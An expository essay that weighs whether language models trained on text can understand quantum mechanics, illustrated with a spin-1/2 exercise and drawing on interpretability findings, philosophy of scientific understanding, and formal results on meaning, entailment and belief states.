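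Alexander cites Anthropic's research into the internal workings of its model Claude as it predicts where lines end in fixed-width text, a task that is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curves. This method of counting and comparing does not resemble a table of which word tends to follow which.

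Alexander's essay gives good reason not to infer from the training task alone that a model can contain only word statistics, but it doesn't establish what any particular model contains. Evolution produced brains that can do calculus, yet for most of human history nobody did calculus. The line-break finding also comes from a favourable case, since a line of fixed-width text ends every dozen words or so. Training therefore rewards counting characters far more often than halving the angle in spin problems.

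### Combining skills that nobody has combined before

Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind tried to state the argument mathematically. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024), they imagined two rows of points. The upper points are pieces of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, and the lower points are skills a reader might need, such as recognising irony or dividing two numbers. Lines connect each text to the skills it requires, and the theory treats these connections as random.

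A model fails on a text if it predicts the text badly, and it is competent at a skill if it fails on only a small share of the texts connected to that skill. Arora and Goyal then used the scaling laws, formulas for how the loss falls as developers increase the size of a model or its training data. A lower loss means fewer failed texts, so the model becomes competent at more skills. The same reasoning applies to groups of skills. In their theory, if a model is competent at single skills, one ten times larger is similarly competent at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger at groups of four.

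1,000 skills can form about 41 billion different groups of four. The training text can't contain examples of all of them, so a model that handles randomly chosen groups must be combining skills that never appeared together in that text.

Arora and colleagues tested this prediction with a method called skill-mix. They picked a topic and some skills at random and asked a model for about three sentences on the topic that used every skill. In one trial, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some common-knowledge physics. It wrote about a boastful swordsman who claimed that his victory was as certain as a falling object hitting the ground, and who blamed any defeat on uneven terrain. Arora reported that GPT-4 passed tests with six skills about 10% to 15% of the time and did far better than the smaller GPT-3.5. Hinton called the work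 the most rigorous demonstration he had seen that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot.

The test result is good evidence against the view that models only stitch together old phrases. But GPT-4 had been through post-training, so the test doesn't isolate what it learned from predicting text. GPT-4 also graded its own answers and those of other models, and a model that misunderstands a skill might accept a bad example of it.

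A more serious limitation for quantum mechanics is that the work, as Arora himself said, concerns originality and has no bearing on whether what a model writes is true. A spin calculation has to combine the half-angle rule with the multiplication of probabilities in one particular way, whereas a duelling story can combine four skills in any way that reads well. The theory also defines a skill by success at predicting certain texts, so a model could count as having the skill "spin problems" whether it had the rule or a large set of shortcuts. Because the theory treats the connections as random, it gives little guidance about rare subjects. A network's total loss could fall a long way while its predictions about spin stayed poor.

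### How strong is the pressure towards the theory?

All these versions of the argument assume that training will eventually reward a network for having the theory, but the reward may be too small to matter. Suppose a model that can't compute an answer assigns equal probability to ten possible strings, while a model that can compute it identifies the right one. The computation saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one token in a million is such an answer, the average saving is 3.3 millionths of a bit per token.

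Other uses of a network's weights can easily save more bits. If the network learns a habit of style that saves a thousandth of a bit on one token in every hundred, the average saving is 10 millionths of a bit per token, three times as much as computing the answer saves. The network also gains less from replacing its shortcuts with the theory as those shortcuts improve. If a shortcut already gives the right answer a probability of 90%, computing the answer saves only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the average saving falls to 0.15 millionths of a bit per token.

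Yossi Kreinin, a programmer, uses a version of this objection in *LLMs aren't world models* (2025). He played chess against a language model and deliberately chose weak moves to leave the standard openings. The model's replies were sensible until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. He argues that the model was optimised to predict the moves or commentary in chess games, and that knowing where the pieces are would help with this "very marginally, if at all". In his view, language models acquire a world model only by accident, and nobody can predict where that will happen.

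His explanation is wrong for a network trained only on chess records. Suppose that a network without a board gives illegal moves 10% of its probability. If it tracked the position, it could move that probability to the legal moves and save at least 0.15 bits on every move. If it gave illegal moves half of its probability, the saving would be a full bit. These are large savings, and researchers have looked for representations of the board inside such networks. Kreinin's claim is more plausible for a network trained on the web. If one token in 100,000 is a chess move from outside the standard openings, a saving of 0.15 bits per move averages 1.5 millionths of a bit per token.

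His games are weak evidence about current systems. He doesn't name the models, and he describes only two games, the later from August 2025. We can't infer from them how often a model released since then makes illegal moves. A proper test would count the illegal moves a named model makes in many unfamiliar positions, without help from a chess program.

Kreinin's forecast that language models would never handle large programs on their own is easier to compare with later experience. He argued that this requires a model of the program. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* includes a judgement that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets more software work done than a week with a full-time junior developer. This is one enthusiastic user's opinion of a deployed system, and junior developers don't manage large programs unaided either, but it suggests that "never"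 was too strong.

### Skills shared by many kinds of text

A tiny average saving per token can add up over a long training run. Over 10 trillion tokens, a saving of 3.3 millionths of a bit per token comes to 33 million bits. A page explaining the spin rule contains about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, so someone trying to compress the training text into the smallest possible file would include the rule. But training changes the weights in small steps rather than searching for the smallest file. If each step used a million tokens, only about one of them would be a computed answer about spin, and the rest would pull the weights in other directions.

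A better reply from defenders is that a network can learn some of what quantum mechanics requires from writing on other subjects. Squaring a cosine is useful for predicting texts on surveying, electronics and computer graphics. Probabilities multiply in the same way in genetics and insurance, and almost any careful argument uses "if" and "therefore" as a physics derivation does. If one token in a thousand depends on such shared skills, and getting it right saves 3.3 bits, the average saving is 3.3 thousandths of a bit per token, a thousand times the figure for spin answers alone. A network that has these skills needs to learn only a little more to use the spin rule, so the saving on spin answers doesn't have to be large enough to explain why it would learn trigonometry too.

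This makes it much more plausible that a network trained on text could learn to do quantum mechanics. It doesn't prove that one will, since a network might learn separate methods for surveying problems and spin problems without ever finding the trigonometry they share. A network also can't work out from shared skills which formula applies to which particle. The formulas for polarised light and for electrons use the same cosine, but the angle is halved only for electrons, and only writing about physics trains a network to make that distinction. Other writing therefore helps least with the knowledge specific to quantum mechanics.

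## The view that it depends on the kind of understanding

If a network trained on text learned to halve the angle in every spin problem, some critics would still deny that it understood quantum mechanics, while some defenders would count a lesser ability as understanding. They disagree partly about what "understanding" means. On a third view, understanding quantum mechanics covers several abilities: calculating with the theory, foreseeing its consequences, explaining it, discussing it with physicists, and knowing what it implies about reality. A person can have some of these without the others, and a system might learn only some of them from text.

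### Physicists agree on the numbers and disagree on the meaning

Any physicist would give 3/4 for the 60-degree exercise, but physicists disagree about what happens at the magnet. On one traditional interpretation, the particle has no definite spin along the new axis until the measurement, which produces a result at random. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, and the experimenter splits into one version who sees "up" and another who sees "down". In pilot-wave theory, the particle always has an exact position, and its starting position determines which way it goes. Defenders of all three accept cos²(θ/2), so counting particles can't show which interpretation is right.

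*Shut up and let me think* (2013) opens with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman: "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." It criticizes most physicists for not wanting to be bothered with what the theory means, though they know how to use its rules and get amazing agreement with experiment. But philosophers have used the history of quantum mechanics to show how scientists come to understand things. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) argues that these two attitudes conflict. They conflict less if the philosophers mean the ability to work with the theory and Feynman meant knowing what it says about reality. By Feynman's standard, neither language models nor physicists understand quantum mechanics.

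In the video *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2023) used this comparison to defend chatbots. She began with the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. According to TwinMind's automatic summary of the video, Hossenfelder replied that quantum mechanics works much like the room, since physicists have a book of equations and instructions, and a computer often does the steps between the question and the answer.

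She took understanding something to mean having an internal model of it that is reasonably correct and useful. By that definition, physicists understand quantum mechanics, because they have such a model in the equations, which they have applied many times. They run into trouble when they try to put the equations into everyday words. She argued that neural networks must have a model too, because they extract patterns and apply them to new cases, but that it is often a poor one. For example, ChatGPT gave her the correct latitudes of Windsor in England (51.5 degrees north) and Toronto (43.7 degrees north), but then said that Toronto was further north.

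The "must" is too strong, because a network that isn't a lookup table could still rely on a collection of shortcuts. But one of her questions is a good way to look for the difference. Two particles are entangled so that their spins, measured along the same axis, always come out opposite. If someone flips the spin of one particle, what happens to the other? ChatGPT got this wrong, and the right answer is that nothing happens. The pair starts in the state

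(|up, down⟩ − |down, up⟩)/√2,

and flipping the first spin changes it to

(|down, down⟩ − |up, up⟩)/√2.

In both states the second particle comes out "up" with probability (1/√2)² = 1/2. The flip changes only how the two results compare, so they now agree along this axis. Popular articles often say that acting on one entangled particle instantly affects its partner, so a system that had learned the phrase and not the equations would give the wrong answer. A chatbot's failure in March 2023 is weak evidence about later systems, but the popular account and the theory still give different answers to the question.

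### Foreseeing a result without calculating it

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a criterion based on how scientists work. A theory is intelligible to scientists in some context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. This wording comes from de Regt's later book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. For example, someone who understands the theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

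The context matters because scientists have different skills. In 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's used tables of numbers called matrices, and Schrödinger's used waves. The two give the same predictions, but many physicists found the waves easier to reason about because they could picture them.

To meet this criterion in the spin example, a system would have to see that the chance of "up" falls steadily as the magnet turns, from certainty at 0 degrees to zero at 180. It would then see immediately that the common mistaken formula, cos²θ, must be wrong, because it rises again after 90 degrees. A harder question involves a second magnet. A particle prepared "up" never comes out "up" at a magnet turned to 180 degrees. But if the experimenter adds a magnet at 90 degrees in between and keeps only the particles that come out "up" there, a quarter of the original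 particles come out "up" at the last magnet. This happens because the middle measurement leaves the particles it keeps pointing sideways, so half pass the middle magnet and half of those pass the last.

That puzzle is well known in its version with polarising filters, so a system could have memorised the answer. An examiner could instead ask whether more or fewer particles get through if the experimenter makes the half-turn in ten steps of 18 degrees. More get through, because each small turn loses very few particles. The share is cos²(9°) raised to the tenth power, or about 78%, but a physicist can tell that it increases without calculating it.

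The condition "without exact calculation" is awkward to apply to a machine. People reason qualitatively partly because exact calculation is slow, whereas a language model does billions of multiplications to produce a single token. An examiner can stop the model from writing out its working but can't tell from the answer alone whether it computed the 78% internally. It makes more sense to require correct qualitative judgements about unfamiliar set-ups, however the model reaches them.

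De Regt has moved in this direction. According to Brain Inspired, a podcast that interviewed him, his kind of understanding requires neither subjective awareness nor a true theory, so he and his colleagues have been working on a benchmark for both humans and machines. Its questions range from retrieving information to arranging it into an explanation to inferring what would happen if things were different. For spin, a system would first state the rule, then explain why a magnet at 90 degrees splits the particles evenly, and then say how the results would change if the experimenter used polarised light and a filter.

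Answering the last two kinds of question takes more than a prediction. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), which applies de Regt and Dieks's ideas to machines, considers a hypothetical system that always predicts correctly. Such a system would greatly affect science, but it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to know why its predictions were right.

### Answering enough questions well

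In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding entirely by the answers a system gives. They start with a set of questions, a probability of drawing each one, and a score for each possible answer from 0 ("ridiculous") to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a threshold, such as 0.001. The second condition matters because people quickly lose faith in someone who is usually right but occasionally absurd.

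The spin exercise shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose the questions use every whole-number angle from 0 to 180 degrees, and a model copies human writers by failing to halve the angle one time in five. It scores about 0.8 on average, which passes comfortably. But suppose the examiner treats one mistake as ridiculous, the claim that a particle prepared pointing down is certain to come out "up". The model makes that mistake on a fifth of the questions about 180 degrees, or 0.2/181 ≈ 0.0011 of all questions, so it narrowly fails.

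An examiner would need a long test to find this out. On a test of 1,000 random questions, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of giving no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that 1,000 questions are often enough to measure the average score, but that measuring the rate of ridiculous answers often takes 10,000. They estimate that a test this long would cost six figures if people marked it. A short program could mark spin exercises instead.

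They also show that explanations can shorten the test. A system that gives its procedure as "halve the angle, take the cosine, square it" has in effect answered all 181 questions. This works only if the system used that procedure and will use it every time. A model that copies the writing might recite the rule correctly and still fail to halve the angle one time in five.

"I don't know" can be a good answer under this definition. It would score badly on the 60-degree exercise, but it might earn full marks if the examiner asked which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

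Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models didn't understand any nontrivial subject, because they were unreliable and sometimes ridiculous. That conclusion applied to the models of the time, and their definition of understanding requires testing each new model. A more lasting objection is that a lookup table with 181 rows would pass the whole-number spin test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would answer that the questions should cover a natural subject, which is never that small, and that two systems with the same observable behaviour don't differ in any way that matters.

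### Looking inside the system

Some researchers think the difference does matter. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is the same as test performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But someone who cares about what is inside the program can prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION would also do better on a test with times missing from the table, so the two ways of judging understanding often agree.

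In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose an internal criterion. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels by what a network connects.

At the level of conceptual understanding, the network links many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation, called a feature. The main example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and its strongest activations were only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore helped to produce the output and didn't merely accompany it.

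A comparable feature for spin-1/2 would respond to an electron in a magnet, a silver atom in a beam and the German word "Elektronenspin", but much less to polarised light. Strengthening it should make the model halve angles where it otherwise wouldn't.

Beckmann and Queloz call the next level state-of-the-world understanding. At this level, the network connects features into facts, such as that electrons have spin 1/2, and keeps track of changes. Tracking matters in spin problems because measuring a particle changes its spin direction. If a particle is measured as "up" along an axis at 40 degrees, the chance of "up" at the next magnet depends on that magnet's angle from 40 degrees, and no longer on the particle's original direction. A network at this level would replace the old direction with the new one as it read through the problem.

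Principled understanding is the highest level, at which a compact mechanism replaces many memorised facts. For spin, this would be a part of the network that takes any angle, halves it and squares the cosine of the result. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and, much later in training, suddenly starts to solve new ones, usually while its internal workings become simpler. Such a change is hard to explain if networks can only store word statistics.

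They add that the mechanisms coexist. One network might have both the general rule for spin and a memorised answer for 60 degrees, and which one it used could depend on the wording of the question. They argue that it is better to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a model as a whole understands quantum mechanics.

Chen and colleagues raise a difficulty for all criteria of this kind. If a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say she understood it. The right mechanism must also work reliably, and to check that, we have to go back to asking questions and judging the answers.

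### Talking like a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime from violent events such as black hole collisions. He never did research in the field, but he learned to follow its technical arguments and join in. He calls this interactional expertise, which means fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. He calls that ability contributory expertise.

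In 2006, Collins tested himself by answering questions set by a gravitational-wave physicist. A second physicist from the field answered the same questions, and nine researchers tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two chose Collins. The test was small, with nine judges and one candidate, but it shows that experts can mistake someone who is fluent in the language of their field for someone who practices it.

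In the spin example, a system with interactional expertise could discuss why students are tempted to use the polarised-light formula. It could also explain why the experimenters who first split a beam by spin used silver atoms instead of bare electrons. A magnet pushes on an electron's charge far more strongly than on its spin, and a silver atom has no net charge. Contributory expertise would include setting up the magnet and suspecting a stray field when the counts came out lopsided. Calculating 3/4 doesn't fit neatly into either kind of expertise, since Collins could pass as a physicist without doing the mathematics, and a language model may do it well without ever handling a magnet.

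Collins thinks people acquire interactional expertise through conversation and that reading isn't enough, which counts against language models having it, although they look like perfect candidates. His favourite example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed new evidence of gravitational waves. It appeared in a physics journal and looked like any other paper. Other specialists had stopped believing Weber's claims years earlier and hardly any of them read it, but an outsider could learn that only by talking to them.

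In later writing on language models, Collins argues that learning from the internet is no substitute for growing up in a society. He thinks this is why chatbots make things up as fluently as they report facts, though he allows that future systems might acquire something like a human upbringing. Collins has described the Weber episode in print, so a model trained on his work can learn what the specialists thought of the paper. This weakens the example as an argument against language models, but the argument still applies to the many judgements that physicists share in conversation and never write down.

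### Students learn from books too

Most students learn the spin rule from a book or lecture, and many never see the kind of magnet the exercise describes. Anyone who says a model can't learn the theory from text therefore has to explain why a student can.

The usual reply is that students do more than read. They solve problems, do experiments and have teachers who correct them. Problems do help: a student who has only read the chapter will often forget to halve the angle, and will stop forgetting after losing marks for it once or twice. Training also corrects a base model, at every token, but towards whatever the author wrote rather than towards the right answer, as a teacher would. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers removes much of that difference, so the point about correction is a stronger objection to base models than to deployed systems.

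Experiments are harder to replace, but students can't learn most of the theory from them. A physics student spends few hours in the laboratory and tests only a small share of the rules she knows. If she missed the laboratory course and still did well in the theory exam, her teachers would say that she understood quantum mechanics but was not an experimenter. She would lack part of what Collins calls contributory expertise.

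Before a student reads about electrons, she has turned objects, played with magnets and counted things, so she knows what "turn the magnet" means. Critics can say that she connects the new words to that experience, which a model trained only on text doesn't have.

Defenders can answer with a theory of reference that Chen and colleagues describe. The word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon, even when someone born long after his death uses it, because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him. A student's word "electron" refers to electrons through her teachers, their books and the experimenters who wrote about them. Some philosophers argue that a language model is at the end of the same kind of chain. Others insist that each member of the chain must have intentions or senses, as Bender and Koller's octopus argument also implies.

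The comparison with students refutes the claim that nobody can learn a physical theory from text, but not the narrower claim that a reader needs some experience of the world first. The narrower claim is strongest for the meaning of words like "magnet" and weakest for the mathematics, where a student's childhood experience doesn't help her decide whether to halve the angle.

### When a correct world model may not be enough

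Hossenfelder treats understanding as having a good enough model. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model is not the same as understanding, and that even a correct one can fall short of human understanding. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and a certain domino never falls. A world model that tracks every domino can show that the domino's neighbours never fell, and that theirs didn't either, but the illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime. Another example draws on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order.

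Their third example, which they take from the philosopher Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump from one to another. He wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at sharply defined frequencies. According to Popper, someone who doesn't know this may be able to picture the jumps, but doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

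A simulation of hydrogen is an easy way to test this case. In Bohr's theory, the energy of orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. An electron that jumps from the third orbit to the second therefore gives off 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts, which is red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. A program with this formula predicts the line correctly, but Gupta and Pruthi are right that it lacks something, because it contains no information about why Bohr ruled out the orbits in between.

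Unlike a bare simulation, a language model could learn what puzzle Bohr's theory solved, because textbooks usually begin with it. Popper's version also leaves out part of the history. Bohr first worried about why atoms don't collapse, since classical physics implied that an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and spiral into the nucleus. He took up the pattern of hydrogen's spectral lines only late in the work. A model trained on histories of physics could learn both motives. The case therefore counts against treating a bare simulation as understanding, but it gives no reason to think that text leaves out what the simulation lacks.

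Popper's standard is also stricter than the one teachers use. A student can apply cos²(θ/2) correctly, explain it and predict its consequences without knowing which puzzles led physicists to the idea of spin. Most people would say she understands the theory but doesn't know its history. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that they chose particular views of understanding and that other views might fit world models better.

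They also anticipate the objection that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". They reply that if researchers can add any state they like, no failure could count against the world-model account. That is a fair warning about explanations invented after the fact. It has less force when a researcher says in advance which internal activity represents "prime" and predicts that changing it will make the network expect the dominoes to fall along the other path, because an experiment could then prove her wrong.

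## What a perfect model of text would have to contain

People who disagree about what understanding requires can still agree on what information the text distribution contains, because that is partly a mathematical question. An ideal text model provides exactly the information that follows from the probabilities in that distribution. Researchers have proved that some kinds of information follow from such probabilities and that others do not. The proofs rely on simplified writers and languages, and none is about physics, but each has a counterpart in the spin exercise.

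### Learning meaning from true statements

Bender and Koller accepted that a model trained on Java code might learn something from unit tests. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from them. For example, the assertion in "x = 3; assert x == 3" makes the program fail unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly write tests that they expect to pass, so many such tests together give a learner evidence about which expressions have the same value. Physics texts contain similar statements, such as cos²(30°) = 3/4.

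Merrill and colleagues made the problem easier than it would be with real text. Their learner can submit any two expressions with any surrounding text, and it is always told correctly whether they have the same value there. After a finite number of these queries, it must give each expression a label. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two labels and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context. This tests only whether the learner can work out which expressions match. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the object a word refers to, a system trained only on text doesn't have it.

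The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first yes and uses that string's position in the order as the target's label. The searches for "2+2" and "3+1" both stop at "4", so the two expressions get the same label. "cos²(30°)", "3/4" and "0.75" would also share a label. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the target itself if nothing earlier matches. This method would be far too slow to use, but it shows that true statements of equality can be enough to group expressions by value.

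In most writing, what an expression refers to depends on context. The symbol θ stands for 60 degrees in one exercise and 74 in the next, and "it" can refer to almost anything. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can fail once values depend on context. In their example, each program contains a number n and a function that returns "True" if n is less than M. M is the same in every program but unknown to the learner, and it may be infinite. The learner has to work out which values of n make the function return "True".

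Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,000,001, in which case the function returns "False" from that number onwards. After any finite set of questions, the exceptions could still begin just above the largest number the learner tried.

This result isn't specific to text, although Merrill and colleagues take it as support for Bender and Koller. A learner that could run the programs would be no better off, because running one for a particular n gives the same information as the question about that n. Similarly, physicists who have tested a law up to some energy can't rule out that it fails at higher energies. The standard also allows no mistakes. Given an upper limit of a million on n, the learner could find where the exceptions begin with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving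 the range.

An appendix to the paper considers text by many authors who disagree, which is closer to the web. Here the learner finds out only whether at least one author would treat two statements as equivalent. Suppose Anna rejects both statements, and so treats them as equivalent. The learner then gets a yes whether Ben rejects both or accepts the second, so even unlimited questions won't reveal whether anyone accepts the second statement. But an ideal text model has much more information than these answers, including how often authors write each statement. It would give the second statement a higher probability if people like Ben kept asserting it.

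### Reading entailment from probabilities

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* uses those frequencies and reaches a more optimistic result. It proves that, for certain kinds of writers, entailment between sentences produces a recognisable pattern in the probabilities of texts. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

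The simplest version assumes a writer who picks at random among the sentences she believes. Suppose an experimenter has sent ten particles through a magnet, and it is equally likely that all, only some or none of them came out "up". At each step of her report she can write "All came out up", write "At least one came out up", or stop, and she chooses with equal probability among the honest options. She has three honest options if all the particles came out "up" and two if only some did. If none did, she can only stop.

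Her report begins with "All came out up" twice in a row with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. It begins with "All came out up" followed by "At least one came out up" with the same probability, 1/27. By the theorem, this equality means that "all" entails "at least one". The reverse comparison comes out differently. "At least one" followed by "All" still has a probability of 1/27, but "At least one" twice has a probability of

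1/27 + (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 13/108,

which is more than three times as high. So "at least one" does not entail "all". Someone who knew no English could work this out from the probabilities alone.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. After "I have two cats", someone might add "One is orange", but would rarely add "I have a cat", which is true but tells the reader nothing new. The paper's main theorem therefore assumes writers who weigh how much a sentence would tell the reader against the effort of writing it, and who gain nothing by repeating what the reader already knows. For such writers, the test for whether sentence x entails sentence y is

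p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The right side compares how often a writer who has just written y repeats it with how often she stops. Suppose that she stops 1,000 times as often. If x entails y, then writing y after x is just as pointless as repeating y, so a writer who has just written x should also stop 1,000 times as often as she goes on to y. If y would usually add something to x, she should go on to y more often than that.

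The test has a flaw that its inventors later acknowledged in an erratum. The two sides can also be equal when y almost contradicts x. In that case, y is false in nearly every situation where x is true, which makes it rare. But in the few situations where both are true, y is very informative, which makes it more common. These two effects can cancel out, so an equal result means either entailment or near contradiction.

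Applying the test by counting sentences would also require an enormous amount of text. The paper estimates that four-word sentences would require about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3, its large 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as many. A trained model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People do this so rarely that training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate.

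The 2024 tests by Merrill and colleagues came out reversed, with entailed sentences scoring as more likely continuations. They tested models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on pairs of sentences that people had labelled. Models that predicted web text better also tended to do better on the reversed test. In one model they followed through training, scores on three sets of sentence pairs rose sharply after about a billion tokens. The original direction still worked better for sentences that differed in "and" or "or".

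To find out why, they took runs of six sentences from several kinds of writing and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. This was true of 0.24% of the runs from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from news stories. They estimated that writers who avoided redundancy would write an entailed sentence in fewer than one case in 10,000. Many of the entailed sentences were repetitions, like this one from a restaurant reviewer complaining about a lemon in his beer: "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or conclusions of an argument.

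Physics texts state conclusions especially often. In "half of 60 degrees is 30 degrees, the cosine of that is √3/2, so the chance is 3/4", the last statement follows from the others, and the author writes it for that reason. A theory that assumes writers never state what the reader could deduce fits such texts badly. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make its conclusion easier to take in, and so more worth writing, but they don't have a theorem that predicts when the test will reverse. Their results still show that trained models' probabilities contain some information about entailment.

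Another obstacle to getting physics from the theorem is that its "situations" are the states of affairs that writers believe in. "The magnet is at 60 degrees to the spin" entails "the chance of 'up' is 3/4" only if no writer's beliefs make the first true and the second false. A single author who sincerely believes that the formula is cos²θ breaks the entailment. Someone could therefore use the theorem to recover the logic that all the writers share, such as the relation between "all" and "at least one", but not to pick out the laws of physics from the beliefs that writers disagree about.

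### Keeping track of a hidden state

Researchers have also studied what information a predictor needs about whatever produced the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from a process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it produces a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The predictor receives the tokens but not the states. To predict as well as possible, it needs a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

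A laboratory log of spin measurements is a small example. The particles all arrive with the same spin direction. The magnet is set at either 60 degrees to that direction, where the chance of "up" is 3/4, or 120 degrees, where the chance is 1/4. After each particle, an assistant switches the magnet to the other setting with probability 1/10. The log contains only the results.

At first the two settings are equally likely. If the first result is "up", the chance that the magnet was at 60 degrees for that particle rises to

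(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

The assistant may then have moved it, so the chance that it is at 60 degrees for the next particle is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The chance that the next result is "up" is therefore 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows.

| Log so far | Chance that the magnet is at 60° | Chance that the next result is "up" |
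|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| up | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| up, up | 0.80 | 0.650 |
| up, down | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| down, up | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The last two rows contain the same results in a different order, but their predictions differ because the more recent result is better evidence of where the magnet is now. Even after a long run of "up", the probability that the magnet is at 60 degrees never exceeds about 86%, since the assistant might just have moved it.

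Shai and colleagues write the same calculation for any number of states as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the old belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability, for each pair of states, that the process produces token x and moves from the first state to the second. **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to one. For "up", the example's table has rows (0.675, 0.075) and (0.025, 0.225). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.35, 0.15), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.70, 0.30), as before.

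The assistant always knows where the magnet is and doesn't need this calculation, but a predictor must represent how the laboratory works and also infer its current state from the log. This makes precise Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A model makes the same kind of inference when it uses the opening lines of a solution to determine whether the author is careful or hasty.

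In the laboratory example, a predictor could keep only the chance of the next "up", because the chance that the magnet is at 60 degrees follows from it, but that isn't always enough. Suppose a process produces two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor that discards the first bit can't reliably predict the third. So a predictor sometimes has to keep information that doesn't affect its next prediction but will affect a later one.

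Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this process and on another with three hidden states. They looked for a linear formula that converts a network's activations into the correct belief state. For the three-state process, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and applying the formula to the network's activations produced the same shape. The formula also worked on inputs not used to fit it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the shape disappeared, so the fitting method alone couldn't have produced it.

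The process with matching bits is a stronger test, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The researchers found these belief states only when they combined activations from all the network's layers. The final layer, which produces the next prediction, didn't represent them well.

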